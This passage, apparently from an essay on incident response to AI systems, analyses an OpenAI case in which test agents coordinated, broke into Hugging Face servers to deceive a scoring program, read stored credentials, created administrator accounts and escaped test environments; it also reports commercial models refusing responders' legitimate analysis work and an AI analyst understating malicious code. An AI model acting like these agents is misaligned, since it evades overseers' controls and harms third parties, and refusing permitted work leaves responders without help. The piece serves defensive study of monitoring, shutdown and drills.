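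| Isolating a system | Fair | Possible in drills | Minutes | Usually, unless others depend on it | Moderate | Minutes |
| Finding the cause | Weak at first | Rare and slow | Hours to weeks | Yes, if nobody has acted on it | Very high | Hours or longer |
| Shutting down a widely used service | Weak | Almost none | Minutes to days | The shutdown, but not the harm it causes | Moderate | Hours, unless the danger is immediate |
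| Warning the public | Good for what happened, weak for why | Rare | Minutes to days | No | Moderate | Minutes for facts, longer for explanations |

#### Noticing an anomaly

Nobody could have followed the July message board as it grew. The agents sent 70,000 messages in about five days, and a person reading one every ten seconds without a break would have needed eight. People therefore have to rely on software to choose what they look at, and automation bias makes them likely to miss what the software does not flag.

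OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone acted on it, and on 27 June the people who received an alert let the test continue.

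Those staff may have had good reasons. Agents often do odd things during a test of hacking skills, and most of these are probably harmless. But the staff had little chance to learn which oddities come before a break-in, so their judgment that the test could safely continue deserved less trust than their observation that something unusual was happening. The captain did not need to know where the fire was to leave the hot, quiet house, and an engineer should likewise be able to raise an alarm about agents exchanging messages without first proving that the messages are dangerous.

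#### Halting one job

OpenAI now has a central system for stopping models on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and stops the output if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which on 19 July was most of the five hours and 34 minutes between the alert and the first stops. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's computers.

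A faster switch alone would have saved little time that day, because the staff could not tell at first which job had caused the alert. They only later connected it to the hacking test. If they had paused, within half an hour, every job that might have been responsible, they would have acted more than two hours before the agents read the passwords. But they would probably also have stopped a lot of harmless work.

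A needless pause may be acceptable in a research department. It wastes computing time and delays an experiment, but staff can usually resume the job. They can also practise stopping jobs as often as they like and see at once whether it worked, so halting one job is a good candidate for a trained, almost automatic response. Finding every copy of a model takes longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all jobs using the family of models mainly responsible, but it found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

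#### Isolating a system, and reconnecting it

It is often a good holding action to isolate a system by cutting its connections to other systems while preserving the evidence on it. On 20 July, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing network traffic from the environment where its research agents ran code, then decided job by job what could restart.

Its response two weeks earlier had been much narrower. Staff blocked the security weakness they knew about, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let the tests continue. These steps suit an ordinary security fault, and staff may have taken the problem for one. But they did not address agents that were looking for other ways out and helping each other find them.

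Reconnecting a system needs more thought than isolating it, because a needless stop wastes time but a mistaken restart can bring the danger back when everyone believes it is over. When OpenAI paused training and evaluation in September, it said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system with further simulated attacks, Kahn reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run involved, according to 北京商报. The person on call at night may need the authority to stop a run, but shouldn't have to decide alone when to restart it.

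#### Finding the cause

Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July mainly to learn how a test was scored. The first explanation, as The Decoder summarised it a week after OpenAI's announcement, was that they did it to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a short account of the same investigation, explains that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within four hours. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

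The two explanations require different precautions, because hiding the answers would not stop agents that already have them. In August, five weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still described looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, so the published accounts did not fully agree.

Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had about 1,300 long records of agents' actions and reasoning, too many to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In one case, an AI analyst did not make clear that an agent's change to some code was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was.

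OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say that, apart from some removals they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. Finding a cause therefore depends on access and independence as well as time.

Responders may also find that the AI models they rely on refuse to help. Fortune (2026) reports that some responders to the Hugging Face break-in turned to commercial models for analysis, but the models refused much of the work and the responders had to switch to an open model. A team can test before a crisis whether its tools will analyse an attack.

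#### Shutting down a widely used service

When OpenAI paused its research in September, ChatGPT and the models it sells to other companies kept running, so the company got no practice in deciding whether to shut down a service that hospitals, banks or emergency lines depend on. That decision is much harder because a shutdown could hurt people within minutes, and turning the service back on would not undo the harm.

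Few people could have the experience to decide quickly whether to shut down an AI system. They would have to compare the danger of leaving it on with the danger of turning it off, when both might be unclear, and decide whose interests to put first. US lawmakers have been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report published by Rep. Lieu's office. Even with such a switch, someone would still have to decide when to use it.

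A company can make part of that decision in advance. It can ask its most dependent customers how long they could manage without the service, and help them prepare a substitute. It can also build ways to turn off one function, such as the ability to run code, and leave the rest working. If the danger is immediate and clearly worse than an outage, the person in charge should be able to act without waiting for a meeting.

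#### Warning the public

Organisations affected by an AI incident may not know it. Anthropic, another AI company, reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three escapes from test environments. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, 北京商报 reports. A company that discovers such an incident should probably warn the affected organisations before it fully understands the cause, so that they can change passwords and save logs in the meantime.

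A public warning is harder to take back. People may disconnect useful systems because of a false warning, or ignore the next one, but if the warning is late, others will offer explanations first. On 16 September the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang passed on an anonymous laboratory head's view that the escaped agents might have left self-copying instructions around the web. OpenAI did not confirm this, and nine days later it reported that such instructions were possible but that it had seen no effects outside simulated training and testing.

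The *Dali* pilot's warning worked because he asked for one action and did not try to explain the accident. An early warning about an AI system can likewise leave out the cause. It can state what has been observed, who may be at risk, what those people should do now and when the next update will come.

### Whether machines or people should act first

On 11 July agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, and by 05:04 they had shared working credentials among themselves. That speed is the best argument for letting machines respond first. Fortune (2026) reports that under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm or pause the work. A response within an hour would have come too late to stop the credentials from spreading but early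 enough to prevent later damage, because the agents did not run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07.

OpenAI wants to move towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. It is also building software to end a test if staff don't respond to an alert. Its training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

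False alarms are the main objection. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and one of them is dangerous. If its monitoring software catches 99 per cent of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, there will be about 100 false alarms for each true one. Stopping every flagged job is then worthwhile only if a justified stop prevents at least 100 times as much harm as a needless one causes. That is plausible for research jobs, where a needless stop mainly wastes computing time, but much less so for a service that hospitals use. An attacker who learned what triggers the shutdown could also set it off deliberately to take the service offline.

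Having a person check every alert first has drawbacks too. If each of the 100 false alarms took the full half-hour, the checks would take 50 hours a day and need just over two people on duty around the clock. A single person would run out of time on most of them, and those jobs would stop anyway. That person might also start clearing alerts without looking properly, since nearly all would be false. Automatic shutdown can also fail, as it did in September, so someone still has to check that the job has stopped.

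Others would rather slow the systems down so that people have time to decide. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer and again in September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing this kind of training on their most advanced models. OpenAI has also said it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. But 北京商报 reports that Anthropic also paused non-essential training after its own escapes.

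Competitors and attackers may not slow down, which is the hardest problem for this approach. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Extra time also doesn't help people who don't know they have a decision to make. OpenAI had 54 days between the agents' first internet access and the alert that finally led it to stop the tests.

A company can also slow an agent's actions without slowing its research, for example by requiring a person to approve any new administrator account. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. People could easily have reviewed 22 requests, but agents that have bypassed other controls might also bypass this one.

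People can instead decide calmly, in advance, which signs will trigger which action, as OpenAI did with its half-hour rule. On 27 June, the staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. To continue under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false. They could not have done so, because they had already traced it to real activity by the agents.

But OpenAI applies the rule only to the most severe alerts. If someone in June had rated agents' messages to each other as minor, the test would still have continued. Triggers also tend to reflect the last incident, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different. The commanders at Grenfell Tower had a rule for ordinary fires in flats and kept to it too long. A written trigger therefore works best as a minimum. It should require a stop when certain signs appear and still allow staff to stop a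 job for unlisted reasons.

These approaches are compatible, and the best mix depends on the task. Machines can reasonably stop a research job first and ask a person afterwards, because an unnecessary stop does little harm and there may be little time to act. The case for automatic shutdown is much weaker for a service that many people depend on, where it makes more sense to restrict what the system can do while people decide.

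### Practising the response

OpenAI is investing in having its own models continuously attack its isolation barriers. This tests the barriers, but not whether the people on call would recognise an attack, find the right job and stop it. An exercise for those staff would need to start without warning and measure the time from the first sign to the confirmed stop. It should include harmless alerts, or staff could get a perfect score by stopping everything. The faults should also vary, as in the less predictable training at Delft.

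After a year of weekly drills without a failure, a team's true failure rate could still be as high as 5.6 per cent. Drills are probably more useful for finding particular problems, such as an alert that does not show which job caused it, or a manager nobody can reach at night.

Real incidents can supply some of the feedback that responders lack. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Responders would learn more if these reports also covered alerts that people dismissed and whether dismissing them was right.

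Wijk and colleagues studied the agents. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the company had responded, so their report can't explain why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June. The interview method that Klein's group used with fire officers would suit this question well, particularly if the interviews took place soon.
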